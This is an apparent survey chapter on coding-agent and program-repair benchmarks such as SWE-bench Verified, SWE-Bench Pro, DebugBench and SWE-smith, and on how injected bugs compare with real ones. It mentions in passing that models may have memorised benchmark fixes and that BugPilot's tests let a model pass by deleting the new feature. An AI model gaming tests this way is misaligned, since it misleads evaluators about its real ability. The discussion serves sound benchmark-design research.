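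An issue usually contains more detail than programmers give a coding agent. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the problem statements in two SWE-bench successors with 718 requests that programmers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of the real requests, the programmer stated the problem and added little or nothing else. Only 7% of the benchmark problems were that brief. The rest usually included details such as the desired behaviour or steps to reproduce the failure. When Kim and colleagues rewrote benchmark tasks in the style of real requests, the share of bugs that seven models fixed fell by 5 to 12 percentage points. Most of the useful information was in the statement of what the program should do. Steps to reproduce the bug made no measurable difference, perhaps because an agent can work them out.

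### The successors of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified aimed to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and discard those with vague issues or unsuitable tests. OpenAI then published a set of 500 tasks, which became the standard test of coding ability for new models.

Other researchers applied the SWE-bench design to other languages. For *SWE-bench-java*, Zan, Huang and colleagues (2024) began with 1,979 issues from 19 Java projects. They could compile the project for only 308 issues, and this step removed far more issues than any other. Of the 308, 137 had a usable fail-to-pass test, and 91 of those passed a review by ten Java developers. More than half of the final set comes from one library, jackson-databind. The dataset was the first step towards Multi-SWE-bench (2025), which has 1,632 instances in seven languages.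 *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a paper on a repair system, explains that Multi-SWE-bench's Java track uses SWE-bench's scoring rule but has its own test setup and leaderboard, so its scores should be kept separate from SWE-bench scores.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes a benchmark meant to be harder, with 1,865 problems from 41 projects. Some of the problems would take a professional programmer days. A public set of 731 tasks covers Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The makers keep a second set of open-source tasks private, and a third set uses the private code of startups. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, says the open-source projects have licences such as the GPL, which it expected to make their code less likely to end up in training data.

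Besides a problem statement, a task in Pro gives the model a list of requirements that the tests will check and, in some cases, an interface with the names and inputs of the functions that the tests will call. With the interface, the model does not have to guess those names. The added detail also makes the task less like answering a bug report and more like working from a specification.

*OdinEval* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller benchmark, applies the method to Odin, an obscure systems programming language used for software that works close to the hardware. Odin projects have no common way of building or testing code. Each of the benchmark's 168 instances comes with the old compiler and libraries it needs. Each must also have a fail-to-pass test that fails because of the reported bug rather than a missing library or a compilation failure.

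Many of these bugs had no usable developer test, so a language model wrote one from the issue. Three copies of a model had to approve each test before it ran on the faulty and fixed versions of the code. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between copies of the same model is a weak check. The runs are better evidence, although a test that distinguishes the two versions can still reject other valid repairs.

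The best of six models, Kimi-K3, resolved 66.7% of the instances in August 2026. All six passed the test for the reported bug at least 88% of the time, but the other five resolved at most 57.7% of the instances. Since a resolved instance must also pass the other checks, the models presumably often fixed the reported problem and broke something else. The models had one attempt each, worked from a selection of files and could not run code, so these scores are not comparable with those of agents on SWE-Bench Pro.

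### How many of the tasks are bug fixes

SWE-bench mixes bug reports with feature requests, and both count equally towards the percentage of tasks resolved. For one bug report in SWE-bench Verified, the model has to stop Sphinx, a documentation tool, from treating two glossary terms as duplicates when they differ only in capitalization. For a feature request in the same set, it has to add an option to a Django command to skip some checks.

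The tags that maintainers put on issues are the best evidence of how many tasks in the original SWE-bench are bug fixes. Jimenez and colleagues counted 442 tags for bugs, 39 for regressions (things that stopped working) and 167 for features. These counts suggest that about three quarters of the tasks are bug fixes, but the estimate is rough because another 1,641 tags, such as "printing" and "good first issue", don't indicate the type.

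Two groups have since classified the tasks in the successors. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label each task as a bug fix, a feature request or other, and its labels matched human judgement on 95% of a sample of 100. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *One to More, More to One*, used an automatic labeller with 26 task types.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Bug fixes, Kim and colleagues | Bug fixes, Zhao and colleagues |
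|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | 731 | 56.5% | 47.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | Not counted | 89.3% |

The two counts agree closely on Verified. They differ by nine points on Pro, probably because the labeller had more categories to choose from and also saw the code changes, while GPT-5.4 saw only the problem statement. Some tasks are also hard to classify. For example, one issue asks that a Django command stop creating files when the user only wants a check. Kim and colleagues list it as a feature request, but the user might well have called it a bug.

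So most tasks in Verified are bug fixes, but only about half of those in Pro are. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists Verified only as "Bug", although roughly one in seven of its tasks is not a bug fix.

Feature requests appear to be harder than bug fixes. On the 381 tasks that Kim and colleagues selected from Verified and Pro, all seven models resolved a smaller share of feature requests than of bug fixes, by 9 to 17 percentage points. The reference changes were also larger, with a median of 118 lines for features and 36 for bugs. But Verified contains only 68 feature requests, so at least 121 of the 189 in this sample come from Pro, where larger and more complex projects may explain part of the gap.

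The effect of the mixture on a total score is easy to calculate. If a share s of the tasks are bug fixes, and a model resolves a share b of the bug fixes and f of the other tasks, then

total score = s × b + (1 − s) × f.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the comparison, resolved 59.4% of the bug fixes and 48.3% of the feature requests. At those rates, it would score 57.9% overall with Verified's share of bug fixes (86.4%) and 54.6% with Pro's (56.5%). The difference in mixture therefore changes the score by about three points, far too little to explain why models at first did so much worse on Pro. The mixture matters more for interpreting the score, since a model could improve considerably on Pro without getting any better at fixing bugs.

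Two recent benchmarks accept only bugs. *Active-SWE* (2026) uses a language model to exclude feature requests, refactoring and documentation changes during mining. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) contains 200 user-visible bugs, each from a different web application so that no single project dominates, and each reproduced by hand in a browser. The agent isn't given the issue and has to find the bug itself.

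### How the scores have risen

Models have improved on these benchmarks very quickly. The table gives the main published scores, which come from different tasks and different agents.

| Date | Benchmark | Score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | 1.96% | Claude 2 with file search |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Lite, 300 simpler tasks | 43.0% | CodeStory Aide, an agent using several models |
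| August 2024 | SWE-bench-java | 9.9% | DeepSeek-V2 with SWE-agent |
| August 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% | Best at the time |
| September 2025 | SWE-Bench Pro, public set | 23.3% | GPT-5 |
| February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | Best at the time |
| Eight months after the first Pro score | SWE-Bench Pro, public set | 80.3% | Best at the time |
| August 2026 | OdinEval | 66.7% | Kimi-K3 |
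| September 2026 | "SWE-bench Pro V2" | 86.2% | A model trained by Zhao and colleagues |

The low Java score probably understates what models could do in 2024, because Zan and colleagues set up the agent in a hurry and did not give it a working environment for every issue. The last row also does not simply continue the Pro scores, because Zhao and colleagues treat V2 as separate from the original 731 tasks.

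When Pro came out, the best models already scored above 70% on Verified, but the highest score on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page was GPT-5's 23.3%, which seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended Pro as the replacement, after an audit found faulty tests in Verified and signs that models had memorised some of its fixes. OpenAI has since withdrawn that recommendation, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on Pro rose to 80.3% within eight months and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

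The agent software that runs a model also affects its score. When CAIS tested GPT-5.4 on Pro, the model resolved 50.5% of the tasks with an agent that had only a command line and 54.7% with Codex, OpenAI's own agent. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. Switching to Codex raised the score of the smallest version of the model from 37.4% to 52.1%. A difference of a few points between two models on a leaderboard may therefore come from the agent software.

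## Bugs inserted by people, rules and language models

An inserted bug is one that a person or a program puts into working code on purpose. The benchmark's builder changes a correct program and runs the tests. If a test that used to pass now fails, the changed program is faulty, the original serves as the reference fix, and the failing test becomes a fail-to-pass test.

Anyone could have made the faulty version of `largest` this way, by taking the correct function and subtracting 1 from the length of the list. But a builder whose only test was [3, 9, 5] would see no failure and assume the change was harmless. So builders can detect inserted bugs, like mined bugs, only in code that the tests check.

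Inserting bugs takes far less work than mining them, since nobody has to search a project's history or rebuild its old versions. It also lets the benchmark's builder choose which kinds of error to include and how many of each. Once the old bugs have appeared in training data, the builder can make new ones. But somebody usually has to imagine the mistakes, and they may not look much like real ones.

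### Bugs written by hand

QuixBugs began as a game. Ye, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark*, explain that its bugs come from the Quixey Challenge, which gave programmers one minute to fix a program with a bug on a single line. The benchmark has 40 such programs, each in Python and Java, and each implements a classic algorithm such as quicksort. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, describes the one that should find the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

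```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    else:
        return gcd(a % b, b)    # should be gcd(b, a % b)
```

Here `a % b` is the remainder when a is divided by b. `gcd(35, 21)` calls `gcd(14, 21)`, which keeps calling itself with the same two numbers. With the arguments in the right order, the function returns 7.

Repair tools for Java couldn't use the first release of QuixBugs. Five of the Java programs did not compile, three had wrong values in their tests, and nine had tests that printed the output without checking it. The release also lacked correct Java versions of the programs. Ye and colleagues supplied them, along with 259 working tests.

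Two other hand-made benchmarks start from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises that researchers use to test whether models can write code. Each exercise already has a description, a correct solution and tests, so only a bug has to be added. *OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took the solutions in six languages (Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, C++ and Rust) and added a bug to each by hand. The resulting benchmark, HumanEvalFix, is part of a larger set, HumanEvalPack, which also tests whether models can write and explain code.

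Every faulty program in HumanEvalFix still runs but fails at least one test. In one exercise, the program must check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The faulty solution leaves out `abs`, the function that removes a minus sign, so it counts two numbers with a difference of −7 as closer together than 0.5.

Muennighoff and colleagues made each bug as similar as possible in all six languages so that researchers could compare scores between languages. The 984 bugs are therefore 164 mistakes, each repeated in six languages, and are much less varied than 984 separate mistakes would be.

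HumanEval-Java was built mainly to test models on bugs they had not seen in training. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Code Language Models on Automated Program Repair*, found the whole Defects4J repository in a data collection that developers commonly used to train code models. They therefore translated the HumanEval programs and tests into Java by hand and inserted 164 new bugs, from wrong operators to faulty logic that takes several changed lines to fix. None of the models they tested could have seen these bugs, but newer models may well have, because the benchmark has been public since 2023. It also leaves little room to measure further progress, since the repair tool in *DebugRepair* (2026) fixed 153 of the 163 bugs in its copy of the benchmark using GPT-3.5, an old model.

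For the hand-made benchmark *MDEVAL*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2024) recruited 13 computer science graduates, trained them as annotators, and gave them code snippets from GitHub and a list of 47 error types. For each item, an annotator wrote a description of the problem, a correct solution, a buggy version, and tests that the solution passes and the buggy version fails. The annotator also rated how hard the bug was to fix.

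The annotators used GPT-4o to help judge whether each item was clear, solvable and correctly labelled. They then corrected each other's work and asked a senior annotator when they could not agree. Three volunteers made a final check, with a target of more than 90% accuracy.

MdEval has 1,299 items for each of its three tasks (repair, localisation and identification), or 3,897 in total, in 20 languages. The figure of 3,513 items in 18 languages that appears elsewhere probably describes an earlier version. Human effort produced only about 65 items per language for each task, but people can write bugs specific to one language, which is hard to do with general rules. In Rust, for example, a variable can't change unless the programmer marks it with `mut`, and one of MdEval's error types is forgetting to do so.

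### Bugs made to order by GPT-4

DebugBench needed thousands of bugs spread over 18 error types. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 write them, in four steps:

1. They collected solutions that users had submitted to LeetCode in C++, Java and Python.
2. They kept the solutions that passed LeetCode's full test suite and dated from July 2022 or later. About 72% met these and some minor conditions.
3. They gave GPT-4 a correct solution and an error type, such as "faulty indexing", and asked for a buggy version with a short explanation of the bug.
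4. They discarded any buggy version that passed all the tests, contained a comment giving the bug away, or came with an explanation that didn't fit the requested type. Of 3,000 insertions, 79.2% survived.

The programs with several bugs were made by merging programs with one bug each, much as a version control system combines two people's edits. Suppose one faulty version of `largest` has an extra `- 1` on line 3 and another has `<` instead of `>` on line 4. The merged program has both errors, and a model must fix both to pass the tests.

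The result is 4,253 bug instances, of which 2,035 have one bug and 2,218 have two, three or four. More than half of a model's total score therefore comes from programs with multiple bugs, because Tian and colleagues chose that proportion. The merged programs contain 6,622 bugs in total (750 × 2 + 750 × 3 + 718 × 4), more than twice the 3,000 insertions that Tian and colleagues report. Many bugs presumably appear in several programs and so count more than once, like the duplicates in IntroClass.

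Three experienced programmers then inspected a sample of 180 items:

| Criterion | Items that met it |
|---|---|
| The bug causes the intended failure and matches its label | 97.4% |
| The item contains no private information | 100.0% |
| The bug resembles one from real debugging, with no obvious clues | 93.2% |
| All three | 92.1% |

If the sample is representative, about 340 of the 4,253 items have some defect. Most of those are unrealistic or too easy to spot, which matters less than a wrong label would. Because the sample has only 180 items, the true share of defective ones could plausibly be between 4% and 12%.

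The date limit in step 2 protected the benchmark at first, because the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Tian and colleagues tested had a training cut-off of September 2021. As with ConDefects, newer models have later cut-offs, and they may have memorized the correct LeetCode solutions even if the bugs weren't in their training data.

GPT-4 also had to repair bugs it had written itself. Language models may easily recognise the kinds of mistakes that similar models readily produce. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) raises this concern about its own set of 50 Java tasks with inserted bugs, and therefore does not compare its Java results directly with earlier Python results. The concern is reasonable, but it is unclear how much this affects DebugBench scores.

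CodeEditorBench uses GPT-4 in the same way. Liu and colleagues list 14 error types for it and describe DebugEval as a mix of collected bugs and bugs from GPT-4.

| Benchmark | Who or what inserted the bugs | Languages | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | Presumably the contest's organisers | Python, Java | 40 bugs, in both languages |
| HumanEvalFix | Researchers | 6 | 984 bugs |
| HumanEval-Java | Researchers | Java | 164 bugs |
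| MdEval | 13 annotators | 20 | 1,299 items per task |
| CodeEditorBench | GPT-4 | 3 | 1,907 items |
| DebugBench | GPT-4 | C++, Java, Python | 4,253 items |

### Changing code by rule

A simple script can also insert bugs. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) describes a version of HumanEval in which a script replaces an operator with its opposite, so that `/` becomes `*` and `>=` becomes `<`. The script would change `>` to `<=` on line 4 of the corrected `largest`, and the function would then return the smallest number in the list.

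*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (2021) uses rules to insert four common kinds of bug: a wrong variable, swapped arguments, a wrong operator and a wrong constant. The idea comes from mutation testing, in which programmers make small deliberate changes to a program to check whether its tests detect them.

Rules take almost no computing power to run, and the builder knows which line is wrong and why. But a script can only insert the mistakes on its list, and it doesn't check whether a change affects what the program does. If it replaced `>` with `>=` in `largest`, the function would still return the biggest number. Builders can remove harmless changes like this by running the tests and keeping only the changes that make a test fail, but this also removes harmful changes that the tests miss.

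### Inserting bugs into whole projects

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) set up a working environment first and then added bugs to it, whereas SWE-bench started with bugs and needed an environment for each. They had an agent install the current version of a Python project, checked that more than 80% of its tests passed, and then created hundreds of bugs in that environment. Repeating this for 128 projects produced 50,137 bugs, cost about $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one person's time.

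They used five methods. A bug counted only if it broke at least one test that had passed before.

| Method | How it makes a bug | Attempts that broke a test | Cost per attempt | Bugs kept | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Modify | A model gets a function and adds a bug to it | 56.0% | 0.38 cents | 17,887 | 3 |
| LM Rewrite | A model writes a function from scratch, without seeing the original | 35.0% | 3.93 cents | 4,173 | 24 |
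| Procedural | One or more of 13 rules change the code, for example by removing a loop | 40.2% | Nothing | 15,641 | 5 |
| PR Mirror | A model undoes an old pull request in the current code | 33.8% | 5.53 cents | 2,344 | 14 |
| Combine | A script merges bugs from the same file or module | 96.9% | Nothing | 10,092 | 11 |

For LM Modify, Yang and colleagues prompted OpenAI's o3-mini to insert a subtle bug, each time with three randomly chosen suggestions, such as mishandling an empty list. They ruled out syntax errors as too easy to fix. They also forbade comments, because the model tended to add one pointing to the bug. GPT-4 sometimes added such comments in DebugBench too.

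PR Mirror resembles mining, because the bug it brings back may be one the project really had, but it doesn't require the project's old libraries. It is the most expensive method per attempt because the model has to rewrite whole files. Two thirds of the attempts broke no test.

An attempt to insert a bug can fail either because the change did no harm or because no test covers the code. Because of the missing tests, the surviving bugs come from the better-tested parts of each project, which are probably not where most real bugs go unnoticed.

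No user has reported an inserted bug, so a model also has to write the problem statement. Yang and colleagues gave a model the change that caused the bug, a failing test and the test output, and asked for something like a GitHub issue. The model is shown the cause, which a real user usually doesn't know, and could reveal it in the report. *SWE-Hub* (Baidu's Qianfan Team, 2026) therefore requires the reports for some of its inserted bugs to describe only what a user would see. Those bugs involve several files or modules, so the failure may show up far from the faulty code. LM Modify, LM Rewrite and the procedural rules, by contrast, each change a single function or class.

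In SWE-smith, the agent can also see and run the failing tests, which SWE-bench hides. The agent can therefore check its fix as it works, so scores on SWE-smith would not be comparable with scores on SWE-bench. Yang and colleagues intended the bugs for training, where comparability matters less.

Other researchers have tried to make inserted bugs resemble real ones. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a model that learns from past bug fixes how to insert similar bugs into new code. It also describes an earlier system, SWE-Mirror, which recreates a real issue from one project in another.

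### Mistakes that nobody asked for

In LM Rewrite, Yang and colleagues ask a model to write a working function and keep the attempts that break something. The model doesn't have to imagine a bug, so the mistakes are genuine, although a model made them and not a person.

*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to larger changes. The researchers told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to think up new features for the 128 SWE-smith projects and add them without breaking what already worked. If an existing test then failed, they recorded a bug. In one case, the agent added a token-counting feature and broke a test in a seemingly unrelated part of the project.

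The changes that cause these bugs average 4.2 files and 4,376 tokens, compared with 1.3 files and 435 tokens when Sonwane and colleagues told the same agent to insert a bug. A model trying to fix one of these bugs has far more new code to search, and the researchers found that they were harder for Claude Sonnet 4 to fix.

According to the diagram of BugPilot's method, however, if all the tests still pass, the agent has to keep changing the code until one fails. Bugs that arise this way are hardly accidental. The reference fix is also a problem. Undoing an ordinary inserted bug restores the correct program, but undoing a BugPilot change also removes the new feature. The old tests would accept that, because they all passed before the feature existed, so a model could get full marks by deleting the feature, which is rarely what a programmer would want.

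Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, used the failures of weak models to build a repair test from Django 4.0.4. They chose 359 methods, which are functions that belong to a class, and needed one faulty version of each. They got them in stages:

| Source of the faulty method | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Failed attempts by Qwen3-32B, in three runs | 89 |
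| Failed attempts by the smaller Qwen3-8B, on methods that the first model got right | 83 |
| Failed attempts by the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, on methods that were still left | 126 |
| Random shuffling of parts of the code, where all three models had succeeded | 61 |

To find out which tests check a method, Shibaev and colleagues replaced its body with a line that returns nothing and noted which of Django's tests failed. If no test failed, they dropped the method. The model receives the whole source file and the tests' error output, and must find the broken method and return a corrected version. A repair counts if it passes the tests for that method.

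The best of eight commercial models, GPT-5, repaired 79.7% of the methods in one attempt, and Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 78.3%. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. These rates are hard to interpret because they average over very different bugs. A mistake by Qwen3-32B may be a subtle misunderstanding of how Django works, while a shuffled line may be obvious nonsense to any programmer. Half the methods are also no more than four lines long, so a model can rewrite them from scratch.

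A practical advantage of this method is that the builder can replace the weak models as they become outdated. If current models solve nearly everything in the test, the next version can use their failures.

### When the label is wrong

Inserting a bug assumes that the original program is correct and that the changed one is not. Farrag checked both assumptions for a collection of paired programs that other researchers had released for a study of code review. The collection draws on HumanEval, QuixBugs and MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

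The test code in the MBPP part defined the checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded counted as passing, including 252 that were supposed to be faulty. Of the 528 distinct buggy programs, 277 did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation. Forty of those differed from the supposedly correct version only in indentation.

HumanEval was better, but 5 of its 164 buggy programs passed a stronger set of tests and 17 of the programs it labelled correct failed them. Among the programs that survived the audit, Farrag later found inputs that exposed defects in 79 of the 424 labelled correct. Many of these were Java translations with faults that the Python originals did not have, such as numbers growing too large for their type.

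Simple checks can prevent the cruder errors. Tian and colleagues required the original program to pass LeetCode's full test suite and the buggy version to fail at least one test. These checks would have excluded every MBPP program that Farrag found passing. But no test suite can guarantee that the original is correct. If it isn't, the benchmark may reject a repair because it is more correct than the reference fix.

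Such errors matter more as models improve. Farrag asked six small models from late 2026, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, to review the programs that remained after the audit. The models missed only 0.8% of the buggy programs. When they rejected a buggy program, their fix passed the tests 91.5% of the time on HumanEval and 90.7% on QuixBugs. With so few failures left, a handful of wrong labels could decide which of two models scores higher.

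## Whether inserted bugs resemble real ones

A score on inserted bugs is only useful if it helps predict how a model will do on bugs that nobody planned. Researchers have compared the two kinds in several ways, but they often run three questions together:

- Do inserted bugs look like naturally occurring ones?
- Are they as hard?
- Do they rank models in the same order?

A benchmark of inserted bugs can rank models correctly even if those bugs are much easier to fix than natural ones. A company could then use the benchmark to choose between models, but not to estimate how many of its own bugs a model would fix.

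Whether inserted bugs are easier or harder to fix than real ones depends on how the builder makes them. Changing a single operator tends to produce easier bugs, while large or combined changes can produce much harder ones. Difficulty is the only question with a reasonably clear answer so far. The evidence on whether inserted bugs look like real ones is mostly opinion, and the evidence on whether they rank models the same way is thin and mixed.

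### Do they look alike?

Tian and colleagues checked the realism of DebugBench by comparing it with QuixBugs. They found a counterpart in DebugBench for 11 of the 14 error types in QuixBugs. They also showed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet a bug of the same type from each benchmark and asked which was more likely to occur in the real world. In 420 comparisons each, GPT-4 chose the DebugBench bug 57.1% of the time and the QuixBugs bug 42.6%, while Claude 3 Sonnet chose them 53.1% and 46.9% of the time.

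This is weak evidence. Both judges are language models, and GPT-4 wrote the DebugBench bugs itself. The QuixBugs bugs are also artificial, since they come from a programming contest, so even perfect judges could only show which of two artificial sets seems more natural. Claude's preference may be chance, because 420 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

*SWE-at-Scale*, from October 2026, has a better comparison, with human judges and real bugs. The researchers reversed 13,407 bug fixes from 688 projects and trained a small model on them to turn correct code into faulty code. In a second version, SWE-at-Scale+, the trained model describes the change in words and another model makes it, without being told that the change will break anything.

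Three software engineers compared each inserted bug with a real one from SWE-bench Verified and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter at work. At least two of the three chose the inserted bug in 55.9% of cases for SWE-at-Scale and 61.2% for SWE-at-Scale+. LM Rewrite, the SWE-smith method in which a model writes a function from scratch, reached at most 51.8%. LM Modify, in which a model adds a bug to existing code, scored much lower.

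If the engineers couldn't tell the two kinds of bug apart, they would have picked each about half the time. They picked the invented bugs 61.2% of the time, which means they found them more likely than bugs that had actually happened. They were probably judging how typical a bug seemed, and real bugs are often unusual.

The researchers also measured how often each method produced a usable bug (one that broke a test and was not trivial) within five attempts at a given file. SWE-at-Scale+ succeeded for 94.0% of files, SWE-at-Scale for 72.6% and the best version of LM Rewrite for 72.2%. If a method fails on many files, the benchmark is limited to the code that is easiest to break.

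In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent insert bugs into projects that train machine-learning models. A language model rated nearly half of the bugs at 4 or 5 out of 5 for realism, and a human expert found 27 of 30 plausible. With only 30 bugs, the true share of plausible bugs could be from about 73% to 98%. The ratings show that the bugs are believable, but nobody rated natural bugs for comparison, so they don't show whether the inserted bugs resemble real ones.

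Every model fixed the more realistic bugs in BuggyMLE, those rated 4 or 5, least often. Many of these were poor design choices, such as discarding too many of the training examples, which look reasonable in the code and do harm only on a particular dataset. A benchmark full of implausible bugs may therefore also be too easy.

#### Types and sizes

Sonwane and colleagues used a language model to sort bugs by type. SWE-smith had disproportionately many faulty conditions and other logic errors. Most of the bugs that an agent was told to insert involved mishandled state or data that two parts of a program shared by mistake. Bugs that arose while the agent was adding features had a more even mix, close to that of SWE-bench.

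But the agent was partly following its instructions for inserting bugs, which had specifically suggested shared data and hidden changes of state. The feature bugs also differ from real ones in size, since the changes that cause them are on average about 11 times as long as those in SWE-bench Verified.

Another way to test resemblance is to train a model on inserted bugs and see whether it gets better at real ones. Sonwane and colleagues gave a partly trained model additional practice on different kinds of bugs, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

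| Additional practice | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Deliberately inserted bugs | 49.9% |
| SWE-smith bugs | 50.5% |
| Bugs from reversed human commits | 50.7% |
| Bugs from adding features | 51.9% |

They take this as a sign that feature bugs are closer to human ones. But the largest gain is only about 10 tasks out of 500, and harder bugs may be better training data whether or not they are realistic.

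*RXSynth* (2026), a study of Java programs that crash, shows that inserted bugs can resemble real ones only superficially. Models trained on artificial pairs of faulty and fixed code could also identify the fixed version in real pairs. But fixes usually add code, so always picking the longer version was right 84.7% of the time, more often than the small models CodeBERT and CodeT5. On the 36 real pairs in which the fix did not lengthen the code, both models did about as well as guessing, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got more than 94% right, so current models do not rely on length alone.

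### Are they as hard?

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from hardware design. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 models whether modules written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, met their specifications. For each of 42 designs, it had a correct module and two faulty ones. One faulty module was a language model's failed attempt to write a correct one. The other was a mutant, a copy of the correct module with one small change, such as a swapped operator.

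The 12 models made 504 judgements on each kind of faulty module. They missed the bug in 28 judgements (5.6%) when it was accidental and in 9 (1.8%) when it was a mutation. Mahmud suggests that accidental bugs are harder to spot because they sit in code that a model wrote to look right, while a mutation changes one visible detail.

Mahmud calls the accidental bugs "real", but a language model wrote them. The test therefore compares accidental bugs with deliberate ones, but neither with human mistakes. The models also all judged the same 42 designs, so a few difficult ones could account for much of the gap. Llama 3.3 70B alone made 9 of the 28 misses. Still, ten of the twelve models missed more accidental bugs than mutants, so accidental bugs are probably harder for models to detect.

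Mahmud excluded six other designs whose "faulty" modules were correct and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. These six accounted for 59 of the 118 misses in the full set of 120 designs. Including them would have made the accidental bugs look much harder than they were.

Most of Mahmud's bugs come from *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (Zhu and Ranawat, 2026), which tested repair. Given the specification, GPT-5.5 repaired 98.7% of 79 mutants and 81.5% of 260 accidental bugs. This comparison is less controlled because the designs differ. The accidental bugs also come from tasks that another model had failed, which are likely to be harder than average.

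#### Bugs in whole projects

Inserted bugs in whole software projects are not consistently easier. Sonwane and colleagues gave three models bugs from four sources. They also report the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified with the same agent software:

| Bugs | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 66.9% | 65.7% | 29.3% |
| Reversed human commits | 63.5% | 68.7% | 32.8% |
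| SWE-smith | 65.9% | 77.5% | 29.4% |
| Deliberately inserted by an agent | 54.6% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| Caused by adding a feature | 41.4% | 53.4% | 18.5% |

SWE-smith bugs were about as hard as the human ones for two of the models and easier for GPT-5. The feature bugs were harder than the human ones for all three. GPT-4o did even worse on the deliberately inserted bugs, although Sonwane and colleagues call the feature bugs the hardest for every model. The sets also come from different projects, which may explain some of the differences in difficulty.

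*SWE-at-Scale* deals with that problem by inserting bugs into the same files that contained the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how many of these bugs four models resolved. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the bugs in the LM Modify, LM Rewrite and feature rows.

| Bugs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 91.8% | 69.6% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
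| LM Modify | 79.9% | 35.8% | 57.8% | 64.0% |
| LM Rewrite | 67.8% | 25.1% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| Caused by adding a feature | 58.6% | 37.9% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| SWE-at-Scale | 48.5% | 31.7% | 42.2% | 44.4% |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 33.2% | 16.8% | 35.3% | 37.0% |

Every kind of inserted bug was harder to fix than the real ones, often by a wide margin. Size may partly explain this, since the bugs from SWE-at-Scale change about 19 lines on average, compared with 14 for the real ones. The real bugs may also have been easier because models had seen their fixes in training. Human reviewers had screened the real bugs' issues for clarity, whereas a language model wrote the reports for the inserted bugs, so the low scores may partly reflect unhelpful reports. All the projects are in Python, so the results may not apply to other languages.

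#### More bugs at once

Benchmark builders can also make a task harder by inserting more bugs. Wu and colleagues used the same 22 machine-learning tasks at four levels of difficulty. A project counted as repaired only if its performance recovered and a language model judged that every bug had been properly fixed.

| Bugs in each project | Projects Claude Opus 5.5 repaired | Projects Claude Sonnet 5.5 repaired |
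|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| 5 | 7 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| 10 | 3 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| 23 to 60 | 2 of 22 | 0 of 22 |

Some decline is inevitable when a single missed bug means failure. If Opus had a 95.5% chance of fixing each bug, independently of the others, it would repair all five in 0.955⁵ ≈ 79% of projects, or about 17 of 22, but it did so in only 7. Opus often restored most of a project's performance while leaving some bugs in place, so the strict scoring rule also contributes to the low score.

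Wu and colleagues argue that their tasks are about as hard as human-made ones of similar complexity. They built an index from the size of the project, the connections between its files and the size of the fix. This index explained 95% of the variation in average scores across eight public benchmarks, and their own tasks followed roughly the same trend. Eight benchmarks are few for fitting such a formula, but the result suggests that the size of the fix matters a great deal, and builders who insert bugs can control that.

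### Do they rank models in the same order?

The most direct evidence is from 2024 and concerns older repair tools. Ouyang, Yang and Zhang, in *Benchmarking Automated Program Repair*, ran 12 tools on 140 real bugs from Defects4J and on MuBench, a new set of 1,700 mutants made from the same 17 projects. All the bugs were on a single line, and the tools knew which line. The table shows how often six of the tools produced a repair that compiled to the same instructions as the reference fix:

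| Tool | How it works | Defects4J | MuBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaRepair | A language model without extra repair training | 34.3% | 70.2% |
| RewardRepair | A model trained on past fixes | 31.4% | 56.2% |
| Recoder | A model trained on past fixes | 27.1% | 44.8% |
| TBar | Hand-written repair templates | 25.7% | 22.1% |
| SelfAPR | A model trained on artificial bugs from the same projects | 25.0% | 68.1% |
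| PraPR | Hand-written repair templates | 14.3% | 12.7% |

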